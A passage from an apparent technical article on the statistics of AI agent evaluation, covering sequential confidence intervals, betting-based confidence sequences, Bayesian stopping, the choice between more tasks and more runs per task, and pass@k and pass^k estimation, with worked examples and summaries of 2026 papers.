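With δ = 0.05, the half-width after 738 runs is 0.107, compared with 0.05 for a single planned look. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 4,062 runs.

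Most of this cost pays for looks that the tester does not need. With eight scheduled looks, each gets an error chance of δ/8, and the number of runs for an accuracy of 0.05 at the last look is

N = ln(16/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1,154

Hoeffding's half-width depends only on the number of runs, so the earlier looks don't narrow the interval to ±0.05 sooner. They help in deciding whether p meets a requirement. At the first look, after about 145 runs, the half-width is 0.141. If the agent has succeeded in 95 percent of those runs, the lower limit is 0.809, and a buyer who requires p to be at least 0.8 can stop testing.

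A tester who wants to stop at a given precision can compute the Clopper-Pearson interval at each of the eight looks, again with an error chance of δ/8 for each. If the looks come every 97 runs, the half-width falls below 0.05 by the eighth look, at 776 runs, whatever the results. An agent with p = 0.95 would usually reach that precision at the second look, after 194 runs. Unlike the sequential Clopper-Pearson rule above, this rule is valid because it divides the total error chance δ among all the looks.

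### Stitching and betting

*Stitching* allows a look after every run at a lower price. It groups the runs into blocks that double in length: run 1, runs 2 to 3, runs 4 to 7, and so on. One boundary covers all the runs in a block, so the tester divides δ among blocks instead of runs. The first 738 runs fall into only ten blocks. Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas, Jon McAuliffe and Jasjeet Sekhon published a widely used version in 2021. For scores between 0 and 1, its half-width is

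0.85 × √( ( ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ) ) / n )

(Their formula has 1.7 in place of 0.85 because it is for quantities that vary up to twice as much as such scores.) With δ = 0.05, the half-width after 738 runs is 0.076, and reaching 0.05 takes 1,717 runs.

Some later papers use a narrower bound, which can be a mistake. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, generates answers to one question until it is clear whether the model's rate of false answers is below a chosen limit. After n answers, the paper adds a margin of √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ) to the observed rate and states that the result is a valid upper limit for every n. This is false when the real rate is one half. A sharp form of the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages stray over an endless series of trials, implies that the observed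 rate will eventually fall below the real rate by more than this margin.

*Betting methods* take a different approach. To test a candidate value m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each run at odds that would be fair if p were m. After a run with score X, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may choose λ using earlier results but not the current one, and may never risk more than the current wealth. If p is m, the expected wealth remains $1. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality that covers all times at once, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ dollars is then at most δ. The confidence sequence consists of every m against which the gambler has not yet reached 1/δ, which is $20 for 95 percent confidence.

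Wald's ratio is one such gambler's wealth. With m = 0.8 and λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. This bet works well if p is close to 0.9. A gambler with no idea of p can instead divide the first dollar evenly among bets suited to every rate from 0 to 1. After k successes in n runs, the wealth is then

1 / ( (n + 1) × C(n, k) mᵏ (1 − m)^(n − k) )

The tester rules out a success rate m as soon as the binomial probability of exactly k successes in n runs, computed at that rate, falls to δ/(n + 1) or below. This check takes one line of code. As with Clopper-Pearson, the interval is much narrower for a reliable agent.

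| Method, at 95 percent confidence | Half-width after 738 runs | Runs for a half-width of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one planned look | 0.050 | 738 |
| Hoeffding, eight scheduled looks | 0.063 | 1,154 |
| Union bound over every run | 0.107 | 4,062 |
| Stitched bound | 0.076 | 1,717 |
| Even betting, observed rate 0.5 | 0.064 | 1,262 |
| Even betting, observed rate 0.95 | 0.030 | about 250 |

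### Confidence sequences for language models and agents

Several papers from 2026 apply betting methods to benchmarks. The savings they report come largely from better estimates and a better choice of data rather than from stopping early.

*CELEUS* (2026) addresses tests in which the model has already answered every question in a large pool but grading the answers is expensive, for example because human experts do it. A smaller model first predicts how well the tested model did on each question. The method then grades questions one at a time, favoring those whose predictions are most likely to be wrong. It divides each correction to a prediction by the chance of picking that question, so that favoring some questions does not bias the estimate. It uses the corrected estimates in a betting game to compute a 95 percent interval, and grading stops when that interval is 0.05 wide.

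On three benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 54, 60 and 62 percent fewer grades than a betting method that also stopped early but picked questions at random. Much of the saving comes from how *CELEUS* turns grades into an interval, because a version that made no predictions and picked questions at random still needed 37 to 46 percent fewer grades than the betting method. Adding back the predictions and the selection of questions cut the remaining number by a further 18 to 37 percent. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same grades both to group the questions and to build its interval. In a simulated test, its interval missed the true value 16 percent of the time, though it was designed to miss it at most 5 percent of the time. The interval from *CELEUS* missed it 2 percent of the time.

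*CELEUS* needed a median of between 3,156 and 5,840 grades. For an interval 0.05 wide (a half-width of 0.025), Hoeffding's inequality requires only 2,952 randomly chosen questions if the results are checked once, at a planned sample size. *CELEUS* therefore did not reduce the number of grades compared with that simple plan, and its advantage is that the test can stop at any time. *CELEUS* also assumes that each question has one fixed score, so it does not cover the variation between repeated runs of an agent.

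Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, choose questions using the records of earlier models on the same benchmark. Their intervals remain valid even if those records predict the new model badly, but the intervals then narrow more slowly. In tests on synthetic data, no way of choosing questions was best in every case, and picking them at random sometimes matched or beat the more elaborate rules. One reason is that a question the rule rarely picks needs a very large correction when it is picked. The gambler must then bet cautiously to avoid bankruptcy, so the evidence accumulates slowly.

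Luck is the main difficulty in testing poker agents. Li and colleagues studied 71,439 hands played by 15 agent configurations. A hand can cost $0.07 to $0.30 in model fees. An existing method, AIVAT, estimates how much of each result was due to the cards and the agent's own random choices, and subtracts that amount. This reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Without the correction, a test needed a median of 74 times as many hands to estimate an agent's average winnings to within one big blind, the larger of the game's two forced bets. Tests with and without the correction both stopped early, so the factor of 74 measures the benefit of removing luck rather than of stopping early.

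That factor also depends on a confidence sequence whose guarantee holds only as the number of hands grows without limit. On the corrected results, this sequence wrongly excluded the true value 12.4 percent of the time on average, compared with a nominal 5 percent. With a sequence designed to be valid at any sample size, the factor was only 1.37, because the second sequence must allow for the largest possible result, which Li and colleagues set at 200 big blinds. Its half-width after t hands is at least 4 × 200 × ln(40)/t, so an accuracy of one big blind takes at least 2,952 hands however little the results vary. Even the factor of 1.37 is only descriptive, because Li and colleagues had no proof that corrected results stay within 200 big blinds.

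### Whether the stopping rule matters

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the premise that a tester must correct for checking the results during a test. Suppose an agent succeeds 9 times and fails 3 times, and the tester wants to know whether its chance of success, p, is above 0.5. If the tester planned 12 runs, the chance of at least 9 successes at p = 0.5 is 7.3 percent. If the tester planned to stop at the third failure, the chance of at least 9 successes before then is 3.3 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, the same 12 results are significant only under the second plan. Bayesians consider this absurd because the tester's intentions had no effect on the agent.

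A Bayesian calculation gives the same answer under both plans, because the probability of the observed sequence is p⁹(1 − p)³ either way. The decision to stop depended only on results already seen, so it adds no information about p. If all values of p were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that p is above 0.5 is now 95.4 percent.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies this view in a stopping tool built for the UK AI Security Institute. The tool ends a test when a 97 percent Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it. It assumes that the order of the results carries no information, and Pilditch recommends shuffling the questions. In nine test settings of about 2,000 planned runs each, the tool would have avoided 57 to 97 percent of the runs. The resulting scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006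 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. These comparisons don't measure how often the intervals contain the true value.

The tool also has a safeguard for rare successes. If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, it treats the interval as five times its actual width, which delays stopping. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

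Frequentists reply that a Bayesian interval is right as often as stated only on average over the prior. Suppose a tester treats all values of p as equally plausible and stops when the probability that p is above 0.8 reaches 95 percent. This happens after 13 runs with no failures, 21 with one, 29 with two or 36 with three. An agent with p exactly 0.8 reaches one of these points 11.6 percent of the time. Checking only once, after 36 runs, would reduce the chance of error to 5.2 percent.

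A Bayesian can answer that p would almost never be exactly 0.8. If the values of p across many tests followed the prior, at least 95 percent of the agents this rule approved would have p above 0.8, however often the tester checked the results. The disagreement is therefore about whether to trust the prior. One reason for doubt is that developers who stop improving an agent once it seems good enough to pass may often leave p close to the requirement.

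The even betting method can satisfy both Bayesians and frequentists. Its wealth against m is also a *Bayes factor*, which measures how strongly the results favor the hypothesis that p could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally plausible, over the hypothesis that p is exactly m. A Bayesian can combine it with any prior odds between these two hypotheses. A frequentist who waits for it to reach 20 before ruling out m has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling out the true p, whatever p is and however often the tester checks the results. This stronger guarantee requires more runs. If every run succeeds, ruling out 0.8 takes 29 runs, compared with 13 under the Bayesian rule above.

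## More tasks or more runs of each task

The methods so far estimate the probability that an agent completes one task. A benchmark averages results over many tasks, so a tester limited to 500 runs has to choose between, for example, running 500 tasks once each and running 100 tasks five times each. The better choice depends on what the tester wants the average to measure.

### These tasks, or tasks of this kind

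A company that has an agent prepare the same 100 reports every month wants to know how the agent does on those 100 tasks. Most readers of a benchmark score instead want to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, as a company does when it is choosing an agent for work it has not seen yet.

With enough runs of the same tasks, a tester can estimate the agent's chance of completing those tasks as precisely as needed. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that a tester who knew the exact completion probability of every task in a benchmark would still be uncertain about the tasks outside it.

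An agent's success rate on fixed tasks can differ greatly from its success rate when those tasks vary. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful runs on tasks that involve operating apps on a screen. They then wrote a small script that repeated the recorded clicks regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, where each task starts from the same state every time, the script succeeded 71.1 percent of the time and the model 70.6 percent. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9 percent of the time and the model 45.7 percent. More runs on OSWorld would measure the script's score more precisely but would not show that it usually fails when the screen changes.

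### The variance of an average score

Suppose a tester draws T tasks at random from all tasks of a kind, and the agent attempts each one R times. The agent completes task i with probability pᵢ on each run. Over all tasks of the kind, these probabilities have mean μ and variance B, the *between-task variance*. The outcome of a single run of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this variance over all tasks of the kind is the *within-task variance*, W.

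The observed success rate on one task can differ from μ for two reasons. The task may be easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of B. The R runs may also be lucky or unlucky, which contributes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R, or W/R on average. Luck in the runs averages out to zero on easy and hard tasks alike, so the two deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add up to B + W/R. Averaging over T independent tasks divides this by T:

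variance of the average score = (B + W/R) / T

Running each task more times shrinks only the W/R part, while adding tasks shrinks both parts. If the tester cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the choice of tasks adds no sampling error, so B drops out and the variance is W/(TR).

Take B = 0.15 and W = 0.05. An agent has almost exactly these variances if it always completes 62 percent of tasks, never completes 18 percent, and completes the other 20 percent half the time. If the tester spends 500 runs on 100 tasks, five runs each, the standard error is

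√( (0.15 + 0.05/5) / 100 ) = 0.04

If the tester spends them on 500 tasks, one run each, it is

√( (0.15 + 0.05) / 500 ) = 0.02

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.039 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

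Going from five runs of each task to fifty costs ten times as much and barely changes the answer to the second question.

For a fixed total number of runs, W/(TR) stays the same and B/T falls as T grows. One run per task is therefore always best for the second question if new tasks are free. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, checked this on real data by comparing two ways for a model to search the web before answering. They used about 34 million tokens for each of three designs. With 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search, the standard error of the comparison was 1.03 points. With 298 questions and three searches it was 1.18, and with 174 questions, two searches and five answers per search it was 1.54. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*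 (2026) reports that asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the error from a plan that added questions first.

When the agent attempts each task once, the scores are independent and each is 1 with chance μ. The earlier formulas then apply with tasks in place of runs, so by Hoeffding's inequality we need 738 tasks for an accuracy of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. By the normal approximation, we need 308 tasks run once each for the agent in the example, and unlimited runs of each task would only reduce that to 231.

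For scores of 0 and 1, B and W add up to μ(1 − μ). If an agent becomes more consistent without becoming more successful, W falls and B rises by the same amount, so a test with one run per task is no more precise than before. Ning and colleagues found something similar with partial-credit scores. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate at which repeated answers disagreed from 14.3 to 3.4 percent, but the standard error of their comparison barely changed (2.38 points against 2.36).

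### Why pooling all the runs misstates the error

A common shortcut treats all TR scores as independent and uses √(μ(1 − μ)/(TR)) as the standard error. For 100 tasks run five times each, this gives √(0.20/500) = 0.02. The correct standard error is 0.04 for estimating the success rate on tasks of this kind and 0.01 for estimating it on these 100 tasks, so the shortcut's value is too low for the first and too high for the second.

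The size of the error depends on the *intraclass correlation*, ρ = B/(B + W), which is the share of the variance due to differences between tasks. The *design effect* is the true variance, for tasks of this kind, divided by the pooled one:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1)ρ

In the example, ρ is 0.75 and the design effect is 4, so the 500 runs give as much information as one run on each of 125 different tasks. For the benchmark's own tasks, the pooled variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which also happens to be 4 here.

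Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with completion probabilities drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The pooled standard error was 0.025, while the correct one for tasks of this kind was 0.073. As they raised the number of runs per task to 100, the pooled value kept shrinking, although the data still came from only 20 tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends the pooled formula for confidence intervals, even though it derives the correct two-part variance a few pages later.

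A tester can estimate the right standard error for tasks of this kind without knowing B or W, by dividing the standard deviation of the T task averages by √T. Resampling whole tasks, with their runs kept together, also works.

### Estimating the two variances

To judge whether repetition is worthwhile, the tester does need B and W separately. For R runs per task, an unbiased estimate of W is the average over tasks of

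R/(R − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

where p̂ᵢ is the observed success rate on task i. The estimate of B is the variance of the p̂ᵢ minus W/R. The subtraction is necessary because luck makes the observed rates differ even when all tasks are equally hard.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* leaves out this subtraction, which affects its advice. It reports tests of agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require search and other tools. For one agent on the easiest level, the estimated intraclass correlation fell from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. The paper concludes that testers need 8 to 16 runs per question for a stable estimate, and about 32 on the hardest level. But leaving out the subtraction would by itself make the estimate fall from about 0.64 to 0.56. With the subtraction, an estimate from two or three runs per question is noisy but not systematically too high.

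With one run per task, a tester can estimate only the sum of B and W. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a problem for the first question. The score for these tasks may be very accurate, but the tester cannot show that it is, because the data fit equally well with an agent whose success on every task is a matter of chance. In the example, the tester would have to allow for a within-task variance of 0.20 instead of 0.05, which doubles the width of the interval.

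To fix this, they repeat a random subset of the tasks. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which averages 2W, so in the example 220 repeated tasks would produce about 22 disagreements. Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using 1,100 of the recorded runs to estimate the average over all of them. They used one run of each of 880 tasks and a second run of 220 of those tasks. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals on average than 1,100 runs picked at random, with a median reduction in width of 30.6 percent.

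The number of runs can also vary by task. On a fixed benchmark, repeating a task that the agent always or never completes doesn't make the estimate more precise. The best plan makes the number of runs of each task proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is called Neyman allocation. If the tester in the example knew which 20 of the 100 tasks were uncertain and spent all 500 runs on them, the standard error for the 100-task benchmark would fall from 0.010 to 0.0045. In practice, the tester has to find those tasks first. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) does this with a pilot round on every task, and fixes the weight of the pilot results in advance. Otherwise, chance variation in the pilot results would affect how much weight they receive, which would bias the estimate.

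### What repetition could gain on 99 coding problems

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both variances for 16 models. They collected the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and dropped one because some requests for it returned no response. Each model attempted the other 99 problems five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. They used LeetCode's tests to check whether each program passed.

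They then calculated the most that repetition could achieve. Going from one run per problem to infinitely many reduces the variance from (B + W)/T to B/T, a factor of

1 + W/B

Under the more detailed prompt, this limit had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. These figures leave out two models whose settings were inconsistent or beyond the testers' control. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14 percent for the median model and by about 23 percent for the most variable one. The gain is small because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 percent of the problems.

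The median intraclass correlation was 0.744, and both it and the effects of pooling were almost the same as in the worked example. Pooled intervals were typically too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for estimating the average over the wider population of problems, and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for estimating the average over these 99. In simulations built to resemble three of the models, pooled 95 percent intervals contained the wider population's average only 60 to 72 percent of the time.

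Zhou and colleagues also ranked the models and compared each one with the next in the ranking, resampling the same problems for both. At 95 percent confidence, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The top three models scored 86.7, 86.1 and 84.0 percent, and any of them could have been the best.

These were single-turn problems, in which the model writes one program and cannot run it, read an error message or try again. The temperature was also fairly low, at 0.3. An agent makes many decisions in a row, so W may be larger for agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested many agent configurations on four tasks. In 42 percent of the combinations of task and configuration, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

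The GAIA results show the same pattern, though not for every agent. The limit 1 + W/B equals 1/ρ, where ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, which correspond to limits from 3.3 down to 1.3. GPT-4o had the highest limit on the hardest level, where it answered 6.6 percent of questions correctly. GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent of the same questions correctly, and its limit was 1.6.

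### The best number of repeats when tasks cost money

New tasks are rarely free, because someone has to write each one, check that it is solvable and build a reliable way to grade it. Suppose a new task costs c_task and each run costs c_run. A budget M then pays for T = M/(c_task + R × c_run) tasks, and the variance of the average score becomes

(B + W/R) × (c_task + R × c_run) / M

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on R. One is B × c_run × R, which grows with R, and the other is W × c_task / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

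R* = √( (W × c_task) / (B × c_run) )

For example, suppose a task costs $100 to prepare and a run costs $1.43. With B = 0.15 and W = 0.05, R* is 4.8, so the tester should run each task about five times. A $10,000 budget then pays for 93 tasks, with a standard error of 0.041. The same budget would pay for 98 tasks run once each (standard error 0.045) or 77 tasks run twenty times each (0.044).

For their coding problems, Zhou and colleagues estimate that R*, the best number of runs per problem, rises above 1 when adding a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run of each problem becomes worthwhile only when that figure reaches about 7. R* would be 5 if adding a problem took as many resources as 88 runs.

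Running each problem somewhat too many times widens the interval only slightly. If problems cost a tenth as much, five runs per problem would make the interval only 9 percent wider than under the best plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore see estimating B and W as the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. The pilot gives only a rough estimate of the limit 1 + W/B. With two runs of each of the 99 problems, the 95 percent interval for this limit was typically 0.54 wide.

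### Nine passes or thirty-six

Bjarnason and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, based on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two agent programs at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which corresponds to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation was no lower at temperature 0 for any pairing of model and program, and for one pairing it was 1.2 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 at the other setting.

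They then calculated how many passes a comparison of two agents requires. To detect a true difference Δ with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ )²

passes, where σ is the standard deviation between passes. With σ = 1.5 points, a gain of 2 points takes 9 passes and a gain of 1 point takes 36. Each pass contains 500 runs, so these numbers mean 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. At $1.43 a run, testing two agents for a 1-point difference would cost about $51,000.

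The two papers disagree because they answer different questions. Every pass in Bjarnason and colleagues' study uses the same 500 tasks, so the spread between passes reflects only the within-task variance, and σ is √(W/500). Their calculation therefore applies to the agents' performance on those 500 tasks, and repeating the tasks can remove all of the error in that estimate. Zhou and colleagues mostly ask how a model would do on other problems, in which case the error from B remains however many times each task is run.

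One of the agents completed 34.4 percent of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation between passes of 1.5 points. That implies a W of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. Since B and W add up to 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, B is also about 0.11.

| Passes through the 500 tasks | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 36 | 0.25 points | 1.5 points |

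This estimate of W is rough, because ten passes determine a standard deviation only to within about 25%. Results for each task would give a much better estimate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 questions with five runs each and found that the estimate of W from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. Even with a rough estimate of W, it appears that repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of about 2 for this agent, compared with 1.34 for the median model in the LeetCode study.

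Wang criticizes benchmark reports that use only the spread between passes as their margin of error, because readers usually take the score as a measure of general ability. The same criticism applies to using the 9 and 36 passes to claim that one agent is better at fixing software in general.

Repeating runs helps more in a comparison between two agents than the table suggests. When both agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels in the difference, but the variation between runs does not. Wang compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between runs usually added more error to the difference than the choice of tasks did. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the choice of tasks on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the standard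 error from the runs, so repetition could reduce the variance of the difference by a factor of up to 37. The number of tasks and runs needed to choose between two agents therefore depends on how similar the agents are.

Repeated runs also provide information that an average score omits, such as how often an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts (pass@k) or in all k attempts (pass^k).

### Scenarios, tasks and runs

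Tasks often come in groups. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish scenarios, such as retail or banking, each with its own tools and data, from the tasks within a scenario and the runs of each task. Applying the same argument once more gives the variance for S scenarios with T tasks each:

( A + (B + W/R)/T ) / S

A is the variance between scenarios, and B is now the variance between tasks in the same scenario. More runs reduce only the last part, and more tasks in the same scenarios do not change A/S.

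The data come from Thinkingbox, a benchmark with five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. One model's average success rates in the five scenarios were 0.534, 0.479, 0.457, 0.640 and 0.479, with standard errors between 0.030 and 0.041. Its overall average was 0.518. If the tester cares only about these five scenarios, the five standard errors combine to give the overall average a standard error of 0.015 and a 95 percent interval of about ±0.03.

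If the five scenarios represent business work in general, the tester has only five independent observations. Their standard deviation is 0.074, so the standard error of the average is 0.074/√5 = 0.033. With so few observations, the multiplier also rises from the usual 1.96 to 2.78, which widens the interval to ±0.09. Unlimited tasks and runs in the same five scenarios would reduce the standard error only to about 0.029.

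Whether to treat the top level as a random sample is a matter of judgment. D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps in their benchmark deliberately rather than at random, so they treat the apps as fixed and compute their intervals by resampling the tasks within each app. This is reasonable, but the intervals apply only to those 15 apps. Zhou and colleagues have the same difficulty at the level of individual problems, because they used the newest ones on the site. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

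Related tasks can also provide less information than their number suggests. The research organization METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A recent release of its data contains 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. If an agent's results within a family rise and fall together, the 228 tasks provide little more information about other kinds of work than 79 unrelated tasks would. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) computes its intervals for these data by resampling whole families.

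## Succeeding at least once, or every time, in k attempts

An average success rate describes a single attempt. Some users can try several times and keep the attempt that worked, while others need every attempt to work. Two measures cover these cases. For k independent runs of the same task, each with completion probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k (read "pass hat k"):

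pass^k = p^k

The $5 workflow, with p = 0.9324, has a pass@2 of 0.995 and a pass^8 of 0.57. A company that runs it once a day for eight days therefore has a 43 percent chance of at least one failure.

### When each measure matters

pass@k is useful when something can recognize a successful attempt, such as a test suite for a program. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an early OpenAI coding model 164 programming problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 37.7 percent. With 100 attempts, at least one passed the tests for 77.5 percent of the problems. Without the tests, choosing the attempt that the model itself rated most probable, averaged over its tokens, solved only 44.5 percent.

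An imperfect checker also reduces the benefit of making several attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 percent of runs and makes eight attempts, so pass@8 is 0.83. If the checker accepts every successful attempt but also one in ten failed ones, and the user takes the first attempt it accepts, the chance of ending up with a successful one is 0.66.

The formula assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. Two separate runs of the example workflow, each with a $3 budget, have a pass@2 of 0.754 and can cost up to $6. A single run with a $5 budget has a higher chance of success, 0.9324, because it keeps the subtasks it has already finished.

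pass^k matters when every failure reaches a user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents with simulated customers. GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25 percent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) likewise recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers and pass@k for tools where one success is enough.

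Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the Thinkingbox business tasks. Its average success rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61, and its estimated pass^5 and pass^20 also rose, but the changes in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already complete sometimes.

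### Estimating both measures by counting subsets

Suppose c of N runs of a task succeed. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k of these runs, and C(c, k) of the choices contain only successes. The share of choices that contain only successes is the estimate of pass^k:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k)

A choice contains only failures in C(N − c, k) cases, and every other choice has at least one success, so

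estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Both estimates are unbiased. Any k different runs are k independent attempts, so the chance that they all succeed is p^k. The average over all choices of k runs has the same expected value, even though the choices overlap.

For example, suppose 7 of 10 runs succeed and k is 3. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, 35 contain only successes and 1 contains only failures. The estimates are 35/120 = 0.292 for pass^3 and 119/120 = 0.992 for pass@3.

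Putting the observed success rate into the original formulas instead gives 0.7³ = 0.343 for pass^3 and 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 for pass@3, but this shortcut is biased. It is equivalent to choosing three runs while allowing the same run more than once, which makes the three outcomes more likely to match. If p is really 0.7, the shortcut's average over many sets of ten runs is 0.386 for pass^3, above the true value of 0.343, and 0.953 for pass@3, below the true value of 0.973. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates pass@k somewhat when N is more than five times k.

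### How the error grows with k

Suppose a tester estimates p as 0.95 plus or minus 0.02. The chance of eight successes in a row then lies between 0.93⁸ = 0.56 and 0.97⁸ = 0.78. This range has the same confidence level as the interval for p, because p⁸ increases with p.

A small error in p produces an error about kp^(k − 1) times as large in pass^k. For p = 0.95 and k = 8, that factor is 8 × 0.95⁷, or about 5.6. By the normal approximation, estimating p to within 0.02 at 95 percent confidence takes about 460 runs. Estimating pass^8 to within the same margin takes about 5.6² times as many, or about 14,000.

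For pass@k, the error in p is multiplied by roughly k(1 − p)^(k − 1), so it grows when the agent is unreliable. If p is 0.05 plus or minus 0.02, pass@8 lies between 0.22 and 0.44. If p is near 0.95, pass@8 is almost exactly 1, and the error in p has almost no effect on it.

Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance of the subset estimates for any N. For pass^k it is

Σ (r = 1 to k) w_r × ( p^(2k − r) − p^(2k) )

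where w_r = C(k, r) × C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k) is the chance that two randomly chosen sets of k runs have exactly r runs in common. Two such sets contain 2k − r different runs, so the chance that all of them succeed is p^(2k − r). If the sets had no runs in common, this chance would be p^(2k), and the term would be zero. The variance therefore comes from the overlaps, which become rarer as N grows. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

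The table applies the formula to one task with p = 0.95, for which the true pass^8 is 0.66.

| Runs of the task | Standard error of the success rate | Standard error of the pass^8 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.039 |

With eight runs, the estimated chance of succeeding in all of k = 8 attempts can only be 0 or 1. With ten runs, the estimate is 1 after ten successes, 0.20 after nine and 0.02 after eight. A useful estimate for a single task therefore requires far more than k runs.

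In practice, testers have to put the observed success rate into the variance formula. As with the Wald interval, this gives a standard error of zero when all runs succeed or all fail, as Milletarì and Kundu point out. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 1, but pass^8 could be as low as 0.23, the eighth power of the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for p. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the estimate of pass@100 is 0, but at 95 percent confidence the runs cannot rule out a true value as high as 0.95, because an agent with that value has a 5 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row. Anthropic notes that with leading models, such a record more often means that the task itself is broken.

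Averaging over many tasks reduces the error. If a benchmark had 100 tasks like the one in the table and the agent attempted each 20 times, the standard error of the average pass^8 would be 0.028 for those tasks. Between-task variance would add to this error if the average were used to estimate performance on other tasks of the same kind. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that between 2k and 4k runs per task give a stable benchmark average for pass@k. It calculated worst-case margins of 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points for its two settings on a set of 974 programming problems. This advice depends on having many tasks. With only 30 problems and the same numbers of runs per problem, the margins would be 8 and 11 points.

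### Why the average success rate is not enough

A tester has to estimate pass^k for each task and then average the estimates. Raising the average completion probability to the kth power can give too low a figure. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, with completion probabilities of 1 and 0.5. The agent always completes the first task eight times in a row and almost never does so with the second, so the average pass^8 is 0.50. The average completion probability is 0.75, and 0.75⁸ is 0.10.

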